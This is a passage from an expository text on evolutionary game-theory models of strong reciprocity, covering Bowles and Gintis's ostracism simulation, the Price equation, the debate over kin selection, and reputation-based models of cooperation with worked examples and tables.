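The first term is the effort of working when not shirking. Because it is squared, the first hour of work adds almost nothing to it and each further hour adds more. Bowles and Gintis report that the exact form of this term hardly affects their results. The second term is the expected loss from ostracism. Each Reciprocator watches one randomly chosen member per period, so a shirker's chance of being thrown out is roughly *r* × σ. The last term is the agent's share of the output lost through shirking.

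The cost is lowest where its derivative is zero:

−2*c*(1 − σ) + *s* × *r* + *b*/*n* = 0, so σ = 1 − (*s* × *r* + *b*/*n*)/(2*c*).

Shirking stops once *r* reaches (2*c* − *b*/*n*)/*s*. The July 2003 preprint of the model gives *b*/*n* the opposite sign in both formulas, which doesn't follow from its cost function. An agent who loses some output by shirking has a reason to shirk less. Vilela Mendes's *Network dependence of strong reciprocity* derives a shirking rule from a similar cost function, and the term has the same sign there as here.

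Bowles and Gintis's standard values are *b* = 0.2, *c* = 0.1 and *n* = 20. If an ostracized agent loses 0.3, the rule becomes σ = 0.95 − 1.5*r*. With no Reciprocators in the group, a Selfish agent shirks 95 percent of the time. With 30 percent Reciprocators it shirks half the time, and with 64 percent or more it never shirks.

Unlike the conditional cooperators in Fischbacher and colleagues' experiment, a Selfish agent does not base its effort on how hard the others work. A Selfish agent grouped with 19 Cooperators and no Reciprocators would still shirk 95 percent of the time.

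### Who gains in two different groups

An agent's payoff in the model is its expected contribution to the size of its own group in the next period. For Selfish agents, this means subtracting the chance of ostracism as well as the cost of work, because an ostracised agent leaves the group. With *z* for the share of Selfish agents and *k* for the cost of punishing a shirker, the payoffs are:

Selfish agent: *b*(1 − *z*σ) − *c*(1 − σ)² − *r*σ

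Cooperator: *b*(1 − *z*σ) − *c*

Reciprocator: *b*(1 − *z*σ) − *c* − *kz*σ

The first term is the same for everyone, because the group shares its output equally. A Reciprocator always earns *kz*σ less than a Cooperator, which is the cost of punishing multiplied by the chance that the member they watch is a Selfish agent who is shirking. If *k* is also 0.1, two groups with the same share of Cooperators but different shares of Reciprocators compare as follows.

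| | 30% Reciprocators, 30% Cooperators, 40% Selfish | 5% Reciprocators, 30% Cooperators, 65% Selfish |
|---|---|---|
| Time a Selfish agent shirks | 50% | 87.5% |
| Each member's share of output | 0.160 | 0.086 |
| Payoff of a Selfish agent | −0.015 | 0.041 |
| Payoff of a Cooperator | 0.060 | −0.014 |
| Payoff of a Reciprocator | 0.040 | −0.071 |

Selfish agents do worst in the first group and become rarer there, but they do best in the second and spread. Cooperators do better than Reciprocators in both groups.

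Selfish agents in the first group have good reason to shirk. They put the loss from ostracism at 0.3 and run a 15 percent risk of it, so by their own estimate shirking half the time is worth 0.09 to them, while a Cooperator gets only 0.06. Selfish agents become rarer in the group mainly because Reciprocators ostracize so many of them, and those who are ostracized can join a group again later.

With these values, Selfish agents outgrow Cooperators whenever Reciprocators make up less than about 12 percent of the group. Reciprocators need a larger share to outgrow Selfish agents, at least five members in a group of 20 with no Cooperators.

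### The rise and fall of a group

If more than 63 percent of a group are Reciprocators, nobody shirks, nobody has to punish and all three types earn 0.1, so selection does not keep the share of Reciprocators high. Once that share drifts below 63 percent, some members shirk again, punishing them reduces Reciprocators' earnings, and Cooperators begin to replace Reciprocators. Without newcomers, only an all-Selfish group returns to its original mix of types after a small disturbance.

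Bowles and Gintis followed one group through this cycle in their simulation. The group began in period 320, when agents from elsewhere took over an empty site, with roughly equal numbers of the three types. Reciprocators soon drove out most of the Selfish agents, and Cooperators replaced them. From about period 330 Cooperators also displaced the Reciprocators, and by period 340 the group consisted of many Cooperators and a few Selfish agents. With hardly any Reciprocators left to punish them, the Selfish agents shirked more and multiplied, output fell, and the group lost members. A couple of Reciprocators arrived near the end and the Selfish agents worked a little harder, but the group kept shrinking and broke up in period 390.

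### The Price equation

To find out whether such collapses could keep Cooperators from taking over the whole population, Bowles and Gintis used an equation that George Price published in 1970. It divides the change in a trait's frequency into a part that arises between groups and a part that arises within them. Suppose group *i* contains a share *q*ᵢ of the population, its members leave *w*ᵢ successors each on average, and a share *p*ᵢ of them have the trait. Let *w̄* be the average number of successors in the whole population and *p̄* the overall share with the trait. Then

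*w̄* × Δ*p̄* = Σ *q*ᵢ(*w*ᵢ − *w̄*)*p*ᵢ + Σ *q*ᵢ*w*ᵢΔ*p*ᵢ.

The first sum is positive if groups with more of the trait grow faster than average. The second is positive if the trait tends to become more common inside groups.

For example, one group of 100 agents might have 20 Cooperators and another group of 100 might have 60. The first group has plenty of Reciprocators and grows to 110, while the second shrinks to 90. The share of Cooperators rises by two percentage points in each group, to 22 percent of 110 and 62 percent of 90, which makes 80 Cooperators in total. They are still 40 percent of the combined population of 200, although their share rose in both groups. In the equation, the first sum is −0.02 and the second is +0.02.

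Bowles and Gintis calculated both sums from their simulation. Groups with many Cooperators did grow more slowly than average, Cooperators did gain share within groups, and over thousands of periods the two effects roughly cancelled. The sums must add up to about zero for any type whose share is steady, so the cancelling is not evidence in itself. But the signs could have been reversed, and they match the history of the group that broke up.

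### What the simulation found

The standard simulation starts with twenty groups of twenty agents, all Selfish. Offspring inherit their parent's type 99 percent of the time and otherwise become one of the other two types. Each period, groups admit newcomers equal to 3 percent of their size, either from the pool or from other groups. A group that falls below six members breaks up, and migrants from the largest groups refill its site. If the total population has grown, the program removes agents at random, usually 5 to 8 percent of them.

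Reciprocators can become established within about 500 periods. Averaged over 25 simulations, the long-run population was 37.2 percent Reciprocators, 24.6 percent Cooperators and 38.2 percent Selfish agents. The average shirking rate was 11.1 percent. Since only the Selfish agents shirk, they must have worked about 70 percent of the time.

About 4 percent of all agents were in the pool at any one time, and 93 percent of those were Selfish. One in ten Selfish agents was in the pool, but fewer than one in 200 of either other type were. Compared with Reciprocators, Cooperators were about a fifth more likely to be in a group when it broke up, and Selfish agents were more than three times as likely.

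These figures also allow a rough estimate of how much an agent loses by being ostracized. With 4 percent of the population in the pool and about 5 percent of group members hoping to move, roughly a third of the candidates find a place each period. An outcast therefore spends about three periods alone, losing up to 0.2 in each compared with life in a cooperative group. The total loss is nearer to 0.5 than to the 0.3 in the worked example. At a loss of 0.5, Selfish agents stop shirking when 38 percent of their group are Reciprocators. Bowles and Gintis report that everyone worked in simulated groups with more than 40 percent Reciprocators.

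### What the result depends on

Bowles and Gintis reran the simulation with different group sizes and different costs of living alone and of punishing. Shirking rose and fell as they expected and stayed low or moderate across a wide range of these values. Migration rates between groups and the minimum group size made little difference. The long-run mix was much the same even when groups could shrink to a single member, so the result doesn't depend on small groups breaking up.

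Group size sets a clearer limit, since Reciprocators rarely gained a foothold among Selfish agents in groups averaging more than about 120 members. With the cost of ostracism set at 0.3, Reciprocators in a group with only Selfish agents outgrow them only if Reciprocators make up more than a fifth of the group. Chance can bring together the five needed in a group of 20, but it is much less likely to bring together the 26 needed in a group of 120.

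The supply of new Reciprocators matters for the same reason. With 50 groups, cooperation became general after about 1,500 periods on average, even when only one offspring in 500 differed in type from its parent. With 20 groups and still fewer mutants, it took 30,000 periods on average before shirking first fell below 10 percent. Bowles and Gintis count four periods as one generation. At 25 years to a generation, 1,500 periods are about 9,000 years, but 30,000 periods are almost 190,000 years, longer than the period of prehistory they set out to model. They reply that there were far more than 50 bands of early humans, and that Reciprocators had to become common in only one of them to start spreading. The cooperative group then grows, sends out migrants and refills the sites of groups that have broken up.

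They also suggest where the first Reciprocators might have come from. Someone who punishes cheats among their relatives would become a Reciprocator if they stopped distinguishing relatives from other people, as would a reciprocal altruist who ignored whether a favour will be repaid. Both changes make behaviour simpler, so either could be a likely mutation.

Nobody in Bowles and Gintis's model ostracises the Reciprocators. *Punishment can promote defection in group-structured populations* shows how much this omission can matter. In its model, groups stay together for several generations, then everyone disperses and forms new groups at random. The longer groups stay together, the better punishers of defectors do, because groups where they have prevailed have more time to grow and then supply more of the migrants. When defectors can also punish cooperators, the punishers of defectors win only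 in a much narrower range of group sizes. Bowles and Gintis's limit of about 120 might therefore be too high for populations where shirkers retaliate.

### Whether relatedness does the work

Bowles and Gintis wrote in 1998 that kin selection played no part in their argument. But offspring in the 2004 model grow up in their parent's group, so some of the members a Reciprocator protects are relatives who carry the same trait. In *Strong Reciprocity or Strong Ferocity* (2007), Lehmann, Rousset and colleagues objected that the simulations can't separate the effects of kinship from those of individual advantage. They also suggested that punishers might gain in a simpler way, by reducing the number of offspring their neighbours have and so leaving more room for their own.

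They analysed a model in which these effects can be separated. The population consists of a very large number of groups, each with *N* adults. A helper pays *H* and gives its neighbours a total benefit of *B*. A punisher would pay *P* to punish a whole group of non-helpers, who would lose *D* between them. Some offspring then leave for other groups, and each group shrinks back to *N* adults. If helping and punishing come as a single inherited trait, strong reciprocators can spread from very small numbers when

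*R* × (*D* + 2*P* + *H*) > *H* + *P*.

Relatedness, *R*, measures how much more likely two members of the same group are than two members of different groups to have inherited the same trait from a common ancestor. If *R* is zero, the condition can't hold. If *H* and *P* are both 0.01 and *D* is 0.5, *R* has to be above about 0.04. Lehmann and colleagues calculate that *R* would be about 0.09 in groups of 50 if a tenth of the offspring left each generation.

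The benefit of helping, *B*, does not appear in the condition. Help lets the neighbours have more offspring, but those offspring compete with the helper's own for the same *N* places, and the two effects cancel exactly. Strong reciprocity spreads because it harms agents without the trait, whose failure to help serves only to identify them. Lehmann and colleagues compare this to a gene in fire ants. Workers that carry the gene kill all the queens in their colony that lack it.

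Whether such behaviour is altruistic depends on whether one counts offspring before or after competition. Suppose a rare strong reciprocator lives in a group of ten, with the same costs as before and a *B* of 0.2. When a tenth of offspring leave, the agent gains more from the reduced competition than it loses by helping and punishing, so it ends up 0.006 ahead. Lehmann and colleagues call that selfish. When three tenths leave, the agent ends up 0.004 behind, but the trait still spreads because relatives benefit too. They call that altruistic. Bowles and Gintis count offspring before this competition, so the behaviour is altruistic in both cases by their definition.

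Bowles and Gintis had already tested how much their result depended on relatives living together. On average, an agent belonged to the same family line as about 10 percent of the other members of its group. They then sent a growing share of newborn agents to randomly chosen groups, as might happen if people had to marry outside their band.

| Offspring sent to random groups | Average shirking rate | Reciprocators in the population |
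|---|---|---|
| None | 11% | 37% |
| Half | 18% | – |
| All | 24% | 22% |

Shirking more than doubles when parents and offspring live apart, so keeping families together helps. But a population of only Selfish agents would shirk about 95 percent of the time, so most of the cooperation remains even when families are separated.

The test does not rule out relatedness in the sense that Lehmann and colleagues use. It scatters only newborns, while adults stay where they are. When a group breaks up, the largest groups supply its replacements, so members of a group may still resemble each other more than chance would predict. Any process that makes groups differ in their share of Reciprocators has this effect, and the *R* in the condition is a standard measure of how much groups differ. Frank (1995), in *George Price's Contributions to Evolutionary Genetics*, describes the Price equation as the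 basis of the modern theories of both kin selection and group selection, and Lehmann and colleagues also start from it. Part of the disagreement is therefore about what to call the same process.

The claim about local competition is a substantive disagreement, and the details of the simulation favour Bowles and Gintis. Their program removes surplus agents from the whole population instead of cutting each group back to a fixed size, so a productive group can outgrow the others and the benefits of working do not cancel out. Their Selfish agents also work harder when there are more Reciprocators, whereas the defectors in Lehmann and colleagues' model never help. If *H* and *P* were 0.1, the size of the costs in the simulation, and *D* were 0.5, *R* would have to exceed 0.25. The comparison is rough because the two models measure punishment differently, but it suggests that a relatedness of 10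 percent could not have sustained the Reciprocators on its own. Chance gatherings of Reciprocators in small groups, and the later growth of those groups, must have contributed a good deal.

Lehmann and colleagues' analysis does more damage to another assumption, that a single inherited trait makes an agent both work and punish. When they let offspring inherit the two habits separately and kept selection weak, helping could still spread if the share of punishers multiplied by *D* exceeded *H*. Punishing could spread only if it directly increased the punisher's own number of offspring. Under stronger selection, costly punishing could also succeed, but only where helping was already common. Bowles and Gintis only partly separate the habits, since their Cooperators work without punishing but no agent punishes without working.

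Group members still need to resemble each other when they learn their behavior from others. Lehmann and colleagues show that *R* applies to learned habits as well as to genes. *R* can be much higher if most of the young in a group learn from one teacher. If people copy whoever earns more, as in Boyd and colleagues' simulation, selection for strong reciprocity can be weaker than under genetic inheritance.

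### From bands to larger societies

Vilela Mendes, a researcher in Lisbon, reduced the model to a single closed group of Reciprocators and Selfish agents, with no Cooperators and no pool. The Reciprocators split the burden of punishing, so each bears more of it when there are few of them. With one set of values that he used later with a colleague, Reciprocators die out if they start below 57 percent of the group. From a higher starting point they increase to about 85 percent. At that level the Selfish agents work full time and are no longer at a disadvantage, and the mix stops changing.

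Comparing this with the 2004 model shows how much harm the Cooperators do, since a cooperating group without them can go on cooperating indefinitely. Even so, a few Reciprocators can't take over a closed group of Selfish agents. Like Bowles and Gintis, Vilela Mendes concludes that the trait could become common only through differences between many groups. He also points out that the Selfish agents never disappear. They behave well as long as the threat lasts, and could spread again if society changed.

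One such change is growth. Once a group is too large for everyone to watch everyone else, only a shirker's neighbours see the shirking. Vilela Mendes placed his agents on a network and allowed them to punish only in pairs. A Reciprocator who sees a Selfish neighbour shirking must find a second Reciprocator who is a neighbour of both, since someone who punishes alone risks retaliation.

Vilela Mendes started with a ring network in which each agent was linked to those nearest, so an agent's neighbours were mostly neighbours of each other. He then replaced some of the links with random ones, which left agents with as many neighbours as before but made those neighbours less likely to know one another. The more links he replaced, the larger the initial share of Reciprocators had to be for any to survive. Their survival in this model therefore depends on clustering, meaning how often two people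 who know a third also know each other. He suggests that people who walk past a mugging in a city may be Reciprocators surrounded by strangers with whom they can't act together. The model can't test that idea, but it shows how cooperation could fail without anybody's preferences changing.

In *Cooperation, punishment, emergence of government and the tragedy of authorities* (2009), Vilela Mendes and Aguirre let the group grow as its members prospered and assumed that Reciprocators find it harder to punish shirkers in a larger group. The group started with 20 agents, 70 percent of them Reciprocators, and at first it did well and expanded. Punishment then became unreliable, the Selfish agents shirked and multiplied, and the group eventually collapsed.

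They then added a third type, authorities, who punish shirkers but produce nothing. When authorities were limited to 20 percent of the population, Reciprocators recovered and the group settled at a high level of fitness. Without that limit, authorities kept multiplying, because they shared in the output and had almost nobody left to punish, until too few people were working to support the group. The same thing happened when their numbers were limited but their share of the output could grow.

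The successful case depends on a cap that Vilela Mendes and Aguirre imposed from outside, and on their holding the population constant once the authorities appeared. The model therefore suggests why large groups might need specialised punishers, but does not explain how anyone would keep those punishers in check. In *Sustainability, behavior patterns and crises*, Vilela Mendes (2025) returns to both models and finds conflict between groups to be the more realistic explanation of how cooperation began.

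## Selfish players who act like reciprocators in repeated games

The Selfish agents in Bowles and Gintis's model work because Reciprocators may throw them out. Even when nobody can punish them, selfish people can have a reason to cooperate if a good reputation brings them cooperative partners later. In *Interdependent Preferences and Reciprocity*, Sobel (2005) calls this instrumental reciprocity, as distinct from the intrinsic reciprocity of strong reciprocators. In a repeated game the two can look the same until the last round. Several economists have used this similarity to explain how selfish people and reciprocators could coexist.

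### A small doubt about the other player

In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma described earlier, there was always a chance of another round, so a selfish player who cheated risked losing future cooperation. If both players know which round is the last, selfish players will defect in every round, by the same backward reasoning that predicts that selfish Partners in Zurich will contribute nothing. Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues were troubled by this conclusion in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (1982), because experimental subjects often cooperate for much of such a game and earn more as a result.

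They showed that a small doubt about whether a player is selfish is enough to restore cooperation. Suppose Row is selfish, but Column thinks there is a slight chance that Row can only play Tit-for-Tat, which means cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move. If Row defects after Column has cooperated, Column learns that Row is selfish, and both defect for the rest of the game. So Row does better by playing Tit-for-Tat until near the end, and this gives Column a reason to cooperate.

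The number of rounds in which anyone defects has an upper limit, which depends on the payoffs and the chance that a player uses Tit-for-Tat, but not on the length of the game. With the earlier payoffs of 7, 5, 2 and 0 and a 10 percent chance of Tit-for-Tat, nobody defects while more than 63 rounds remain, if we exclude equilibria that could be improved for one player without hurting the other. Defection may start much later. Kreps and colleagues mention a case in which their formula allows defection in the last ten rounds, although one would expect it only in the final round.

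Column may even know that Row is selfish. As long as Row isn't sure that Column knows, Row keeps acting like a reciprocator and Column pretends to believe it, since both earn more that way.

A player who can only play Tit-for-Tat is rather artificial. In a second version of the model, each player thinks the other might prefer mutual cooperation to exploiting a cooperator, as a strong reciprocator does. Cooperation until the last few rounds is again an equilibrium, but the result is weaker because both players must be unsure of the other's preferences and cooperation is no longer guaranteed. Even two players who prefer mutual cooperation will cooperate only if each expects the other to.

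In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Andreoni and Miller tested the reputation model in an experiment and found that it predicted behaviour well.

### Letting preferences evolve

Kreps and colleagues assumed that selfish players doubt whether their partners are selfish too. Joel Guttman, an economist at Bar-Ilan University, asked why they would. The doubt would make sense if some people in the population really were reciprocators. But if reciprocators earn less than selfish people, they should have died out, leaving no reason for the doubt.

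To study this, Guttman used the indirect evolutionary approach, which Werner Güth and Menachem Yaari introduced in 1992. In Boyd and colleagues' simulation, each agent has a fixed behaviour, such as always contributing. In an indirect evolutionary model, each agent instead has preferences and chooses the action that best satisfies them in each situation. Selection acts on the material payoff, not satisfaction. Someone who hates exploiting a cooperative partner may be happier with 5 tokens than with 7, but will leave successors in proportion to the 5.

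Parents can pass on the preferences biologically or culturally. Guttman suggests in *Restrictions on Interest and the Evolution of Trust* that richer parents may raise more children, or that parents may try to instil whatever preferences lead to a prosperous life.

Because these agents think ahead, they can adjust to the kind of people around them without waiting for evolution to change their behaviour, which matters in a game with a known end. Nachbar (1989), in *The evolution of cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma*, simulated the evolution of fixed strategies in such a game and found that some cooperation could survive for a long time before defectors eliminated it.

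### Opportunists who cooperate until the last stage

Guttman (2003), in *Repeated interaction and the evolution of preferences for reciprocity*, modeled a Prisoner's Dilemma that randomly matched players repeat a fixed number of times. Opportunists care only about their material payoff, while reciprocators prefer joint cooperation to exploiting a partner. In the model's only evolutionary equilibrium, reciprocators cooperate throughout, and opportunists cooperate in every stage except the last. The opportunists are therefore self-interested conditional cooperators, indistinguishable from reciprocators until the last stage.

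A simplified game with two rounds shows why opportunists cooperate. Two players who don't know each other's type move at the same time in each round. Suppose that reciprocators cooperate until somebody defects, while opportunists always defect in round two. An opportunist who cooperates in round one earns 2 tokens less than by defecting, getting 5 instead of 7 if the partner cooperates and 0 instead of 2 if the partner defects. But if the partner is a reciprocator, cooperating in round one keeps the partner cooperating in round two, when the opportunist can defect and earn 7 instead of 2. If a share *p* of the population are reciprocators, the expected gain in round two is 5*p* tokens. Opportunists will therefore cooperate in round one if reciprocators make up at least 40 percent of the population.

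The assumption about reciprocators is strong. When 40 percent of people are reciprocators, cooperating in round two earns an average of only 2 tokens. A reciprocator will cooperate only if exploiting a cooperator feels no better to them than mutual defection, which is worth 2 tokens.

When opportunists do cooperate first, the two types earn the following over both rounds.

| | Partner is a reciprocator | Partner is an opportunist |
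|---|---|---|
| Reciprocator | 5 + 5 = 10 | 5 + 0 = 5 |
| Opportunist | 5 + 7 = 12 | 5 + 2 = 7 |

An opportunist earns 2 tokens more than a reciprocator, whoever the partner is, so reciprocators become rarer. Once they fall below 40 percent, opportunists defect from the start, but reciprocators still earn less. At 30 percent, for example, reciprocators average 4.4 tokens and opportunists 5.5. In this simplified game, reciprocators would disappear, leaving opportunists with no reason to cooperate.

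Reciprocators therefore need something to make up for what they lose in the last stage. In *Public Good Contributions, Signalling, and the Evolution of Trust*, Guttman explains that they can survive only if they give off some signal of their type, however unreliable. He lists his 2003 model among those that include such a signal.

A signal of trustworthiness can help reciprocators a great deal even if many opportunists can fake it. Suppose 40 percent of people are reciprocators, all of whom look trustworthy, and half the opportunists look trustworthy too. If people cooperate only when both partners look trustworthy, and otherwise both defect, reciprocators average 6.7 tokens over the two rounds. Opportunists average 6.05, because those who look trustworthy average 8.1 but the rest get only 4. Reciprocators now do better and spread. In this example they would eventually take over the population,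 so the signal alone doesn't explain why the two types coexist.

### Contributing as a sign of honesty

If looking trustworthy is so profitable, opportunists should learn to do it. Guttman's model in *Public Good Contributions* lets them choose whether to look trustworthy. People in the model trade without a court to enforce their bargains. Buyers pay in advance, and sellers then deliver properly or cheat. Honest sellers never cheat, while opportunists cheat when they gain by it. News of cheating takes time to spread, and after that nobody trusts the cheat again.

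Suppose a seller receives 1 a year from trading, honest delivery costs half of that, and a buyer gains 1 from an honest seller and loses 1 to a cheat. Buyers will then trust an unknown seller only if more than half of all sellers are honest. If a career lasts 40 years and news takes a year to spread, an opportunist who isn't too impatient will deliver honestly for 39 years and cheat in the last, earning 20.5 in total compared with an honest seller's 20. The share of honest sellers therefore falls to a half, at which point buyers stop trusting anyone and trade ends.

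Suppose that each seller can first contribute to a public good, at a personal cost of 2. Honest sellers always contribute, because they get enough satisfaction from it. If every opportunist also contributed, buyers would learn nothing from a contribution. If no opportunist did, buyers would trust every contributor, so all opportunists would want to contribute. When no more than half of the sellers are honest, the only equilibrium is therefore mixed. Opportunists contribute just often enough to keep buyers undecided about whether to trust contributors, and buyers trust contributors only some of the time.

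If opportunists discount future income by 5 percent a year, Guttman's formulas give a stable population in which 49 percent of sellers are honest. About 96 percent of the opportunists contribute, and buyers trust contributors 23 percent of the time. After the cost of contributing, an honest seller earns 2.59 over a career and an opportunist who contributes earns 2.70. The few opportunists who don't contribute earn nothing, so opportunists also average 2.59.

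A selfish person may choose nothing over 2.70 because the cost of contributing comes at once, while the income arrives over 40 years. At a 5 percent discount rate, the two are worth the same to the opportunist. Guttman counts early and late income equally when he calculates fitness, because he assumes that people raise children, or influence them, at an even rate throughout their careers. Honest sellers survive because opportunists are too impatient to maximize their own fitness; if opportunists were perfectly patient, honest sellers would die out. Any discount rate above about 0.1 percent a year is enough for honest sellers to survive in this example, but this condition would be harder to meet if people had most of their children early in life.

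Guttman's model of lending in *Restrictions on Interest* relies on the same impatience. Neighbours in a village make each other interest-free loans in bad years, and refusing to lend marks someone as an opportunist. Opportunists cheat or default too early, and reciprocators overtake them if the period in which people raise children is long enough, usually 5 to 15 years. The reciprocators then spread through the whole community, so a signal doesn't always lead to coexistence between the two types.

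Upbringing might also produce the reciprocators. In Guttman's (2001) *Families, Markets, and Self-Enforcing Reciprocity Norms*, parents teach their children to value reciprocity because they want support in old age. Children who learn this become reciprocators, and the others imitate them to find trading partners.

### When everyone knows how much you will match

*On the evolution of conditional cooperation* (Guttman, 2013) models agents who inherit a preference for matching other people's contributions to a public good at some rate. Groups form at random, and their members know each other's preferences. The only evolutionarily stable rate is 1, at which people match each other token for token. Contributions then reach the best level for the group, whatever its size. This result doesn't depend on reputation or on competition between groups.

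Fehr and Gächter's payoffs illustrate how matching changes the incentive to contribute, although people in Guttman's model value the public good differently from Fehr and Gächter's subjects. A contributed token normally returns 0.4 tokens to its contributor. If the three other group members each match it, the project receives four tokens and the contributor gets back 1.6. A player known to match contributions therefore gives even selfish partners a reason to contribute, and a player known to match less gives them less reason.

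The model explains why people might match each other's contributions, but it predicts closer matching than Fischbacher and colleagues observed. Most of their subjects did not match the others exactly, and some never contributed.

### Carrots, sticks and haystacks

*Carrot or Stick* (Herold 2003) showed that selfish people can cooperate when they know what their community is like, even if they can't read an individual's character. In the model, groups form at random, stay together for a while, then dissolve and mix. Within a group, a first mover chooses whether to help a randomly assigned second mover, who can then respond. First movers know how many second movers of each type their group contains but not which type they are facing. Selection removes any first mover who doesn't maximise their expected material payoff, so first movers cooperate only out of self-interest.

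In one version of the game, second movers can only reward. Herold's example has groups with 20 second movers. A first mover who helps loses 1 and gives the second mover 5, and a second mover who rewards loses 1 and gives the first mover 2. First movers will help if at least 11 of the 20 are rewarders. A second mover's own preference affects whether first movers help only when exactly 10 of the other 19 are rewarders. In that case, a rewarder gets a net 4 and a non-rewarder gets nothing. If 11 or more of the others are rewarders, first movers will help anyway, and a rewarder gets 1 less than a non-rewarder.

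The two types do equally well when 58.8 percent of second movers are rewarders. At that point, a second mover has a 16 percent chance of deciding whether the group cooperates and a 63 percent chance of being in a group that would cooperate anyway, so the expected gain of about 0.63 equals the expected cost. If rewarders become rarer, fewer groups cooperate without them and their preference earns them more, so their share recovers. If they become more common, they spend more on rewarding cooperation that would have happened anyway, so their share falls.

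If second movers can only punish, the feedback is reversed. Punishers lose nothing in groups where first movers cooperate, and such groups become more common as the number of punishers grows. With the same payoffs and a punishment that lowers the punisher's payoff by 1 and the target's by 2, punishers take over if they start above roughly 44 percent of the population and die out if they start below that. If first movers sometimes defect by mistake, a few selfish second movers can survive among the punishers.

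When both rewarding and punishing are possible, rewarders can help punishers to spread. Rewarders first invade the selfish population and get more groups to cooperate, so punishers seldom have to punish. The punishers can then replace both the selfish agents and the rewarders.

Herold's results fit the evidence on rewarding better than the evidence on punishing. In the experiments that Fehr and Henrich describe, some second movers return a favour and others keep everything, as one would expect if rewarders and selfish people coexist. But Weber and colleagues found that some people punished low contributors and others didn't, whereas Herold's model predicts that either nearly everyone or nobody will be willing to punish.

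First movers don't need to know how many of each type are in their group. In *Carrot or Stick*, a later version of the paper, Herold (2010) let them repeat whichever action had felt best on average in the past. They behaved almost as if they knew the group's composition, as long as they learned quickly compared with the pace of evolution.

### Caring more about people who care

In other models, how much someone cares about a partner depends on the partner's own preferences. Sethi and Somanathan published a model of this kind in 2001. According to Noeske (2011), in *A Dynamic Model of Reciprocity with Asymmetric Equilibrium Payoffs*, the weight that person *i* puts on person *j*'s material payoff is

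[αᵢ + λ(αⱼ − αᵢ)]/(1 + λ).

Here αᵢ and αⱼ measure how altruistic *i* and *j* are, from 0 to just under 1. (They are unrelated to Fehr and Schmidt's α.) λ measures how much *i* responds to *j*'s altruism. Suppose αᵢ is 0.3 and λ is 2. If *j* is equally altruistic, the weight on *j*'s payoff is 0.1, so *i* would pay up to a tenth of a token to give *j* a token. If *j* is selfish, the weight is −0.1, and *i* would pay up to a tenth of a token to take a token away from *j*. The weight on a selfish person's payoff is negative whenever λ is above 1.

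Herold describes the result as a form of parochialism. People who are kind to fellow altruists and spiteful towards the selfish can do better than purely selfish people, even when partners meet at random.

Salahshour and Couzin (2025), in *The Evolution of Altruistic Rationality Provides a Solution to Social Dilemmas*, found that a simpler preference can also make agents respond to their partner's character. Each agent gives a fixed weight, *w*, to its partner's payoff and 1 − *w* to its own, and each knows the other's *w* exactly. They play a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. If one defects and the other cooperates, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. If both defect, each gets 1.

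Suppose mutual cooperation pays each player 4.5. Agents with a *w* below 0.1 then always defect, those with a *w* above 0.2 always cooperate, and those in between cooperate only if they expect their partner to. These conditional cooperators reciprocate without being programmed to, because a purely selfish partner is certain to defect and they care too little about that partner to cooperate anyway. Salahshour and Couzin call this rational reciprocity.

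In their simulations, the three types follow each other in a cycle. Conditional cooperators sometimes fail to coordinate with one another, so unconditional cooperators do better and become more common. Defectors then exploit the unconditional cooperators and multiply. Once defectors are common, conditional cooperators gain, because they cooperate with cooperators but not with defectors.

The cycle occurs only if the payoff for mutual cooperation is above 4. Below that, no value of *w* makes an agent a conditional cooperator, and defectors win. The game with payoffs of 7, 5, 2 and 0 is on the borderline. Both thresholds are 2/7, so there are no conditional cooperators between the defectors and the unconditional cooperators. Rational reciprocity could not support cooperation in that game, although a reputation could.

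### How much people need to know about each other

The models differ most in what they let agents know.

| Model | What agents know about others' types | Do selfish agents and reciprocators coexist? | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guttman, 2003 | A signal gives some indication | Yes | Opportunists imitate reciprocators until the last stage, and the signal makes up for what reciprocators lose there |
| Guttman, contributing as a signal | Who has contributed and who has cheated | Yes, if opportunists are impatient enough | Some opportunists won't pay for the signal |
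| Guttman, 2013 | Everything | No, everybody matches one for one | Known matchers give their partners a reason to contribute |
| Herold, rewarding only | How common each type is in the group | Yes | Being a rewarder pays best when rewarders are rare |
| Herold, punishing only | How common each type is in the group | No, except for a few selfish agents if first movers make mistakes | Being a punisher pays best when punishers are common |
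| Sethi and Somanathan | How altruistic a partner is | Altruists can outdo selfish agents | Altruists help each other and harm the selfish |
| Salahshour and Couzin | Exactly how altruistic a partner is | Yes, in cycles, if mutual cooperation pays enough | Each type does well when the type it exploits or resists is common |

If agents know nothing about each other or their group, reciprocators lose, because acting on their preferences leaves them worse off and doesn't earn them better treatment. But selfish agents can imitate reciprocators only if others can't tell the difference. In Salahshour and Couzin's model, a selfish agent has no reputation to protect, because every partner already knows that it will defect. Guttman's self-interested conditional cooperators therefore need an intermediate case, in which people know something about each other's characters but can't be certain.

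In the model of vengeance in Friedman and Singh's *Equilibrium Vengeance* (2006), people also observe each other imperfectly. In the long run, either vengeful and non-vengeful people coexist and both gain from cooperating, or only the non-vengeful survive and nobody gains.

Small groups can partly replace a signal. Noeske cites a 1999 paper in which Huck and Oechssler showed that people who reject unfair ultimatum offers can survive without revealing their type. Herold explains that nobody can be their own partner, so in a small group a person who would reject unfair offers is slightly less likely than a selfish person to meet somebody else who would. This small advantage is enough for them to survive if rejecting an offer costs little, but it shrinks as the group grows.

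The models don't settle how clearly people show their character in real life, which is an empirical question. Guttman points to career guides that advise job-seekers to volunteer because employers take it as a sign of good character. This advice suggests that people read contributions as signals and that opportunists know it. Salahshour and Couzin think their assumption of perfect knowledge may be reasonable in small communities or where people have reputations, but they accept that uncertainty could change the results.

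Fehr and Gächter's subjects could not build individual reputations, so opportunists among them had no reason to act like reciprocators unless they feared punishment. The gradual decline in contributions without punishment is therefore not a fair test of Guttman's prediction that opportunists will cooperate until the last stage. The models can explain why some subjects still cooperated only if their preferences had formed elsewhere, among people who could learn something about each other. Reciprocators in these models prefer cooperating with a cooperator to exploiting one even when they know the game is one-shot, so they don't have to mistake it for a repeated game.

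## How punishers can spread when they are rare

In several of the models so far, punishers do well only once they are fairly common. In Boyd and colleagues' simulation, for example, they had to make up more than 40 percent of a group to earn more than the defectors.

A lone punisher has to punish everybody without help and changes very little. In Fehr and Gächter's 2002 experiment, each token spent on punishment took 3 from the target. A contributor grouped with three free riders would have had to spend 12 tokens to cancel their gains from free riding, but would have earned only 8. Competition between groups can preserve punishment once a group has it, but it does not explain how the first few punishers survived.

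### When people can opt out

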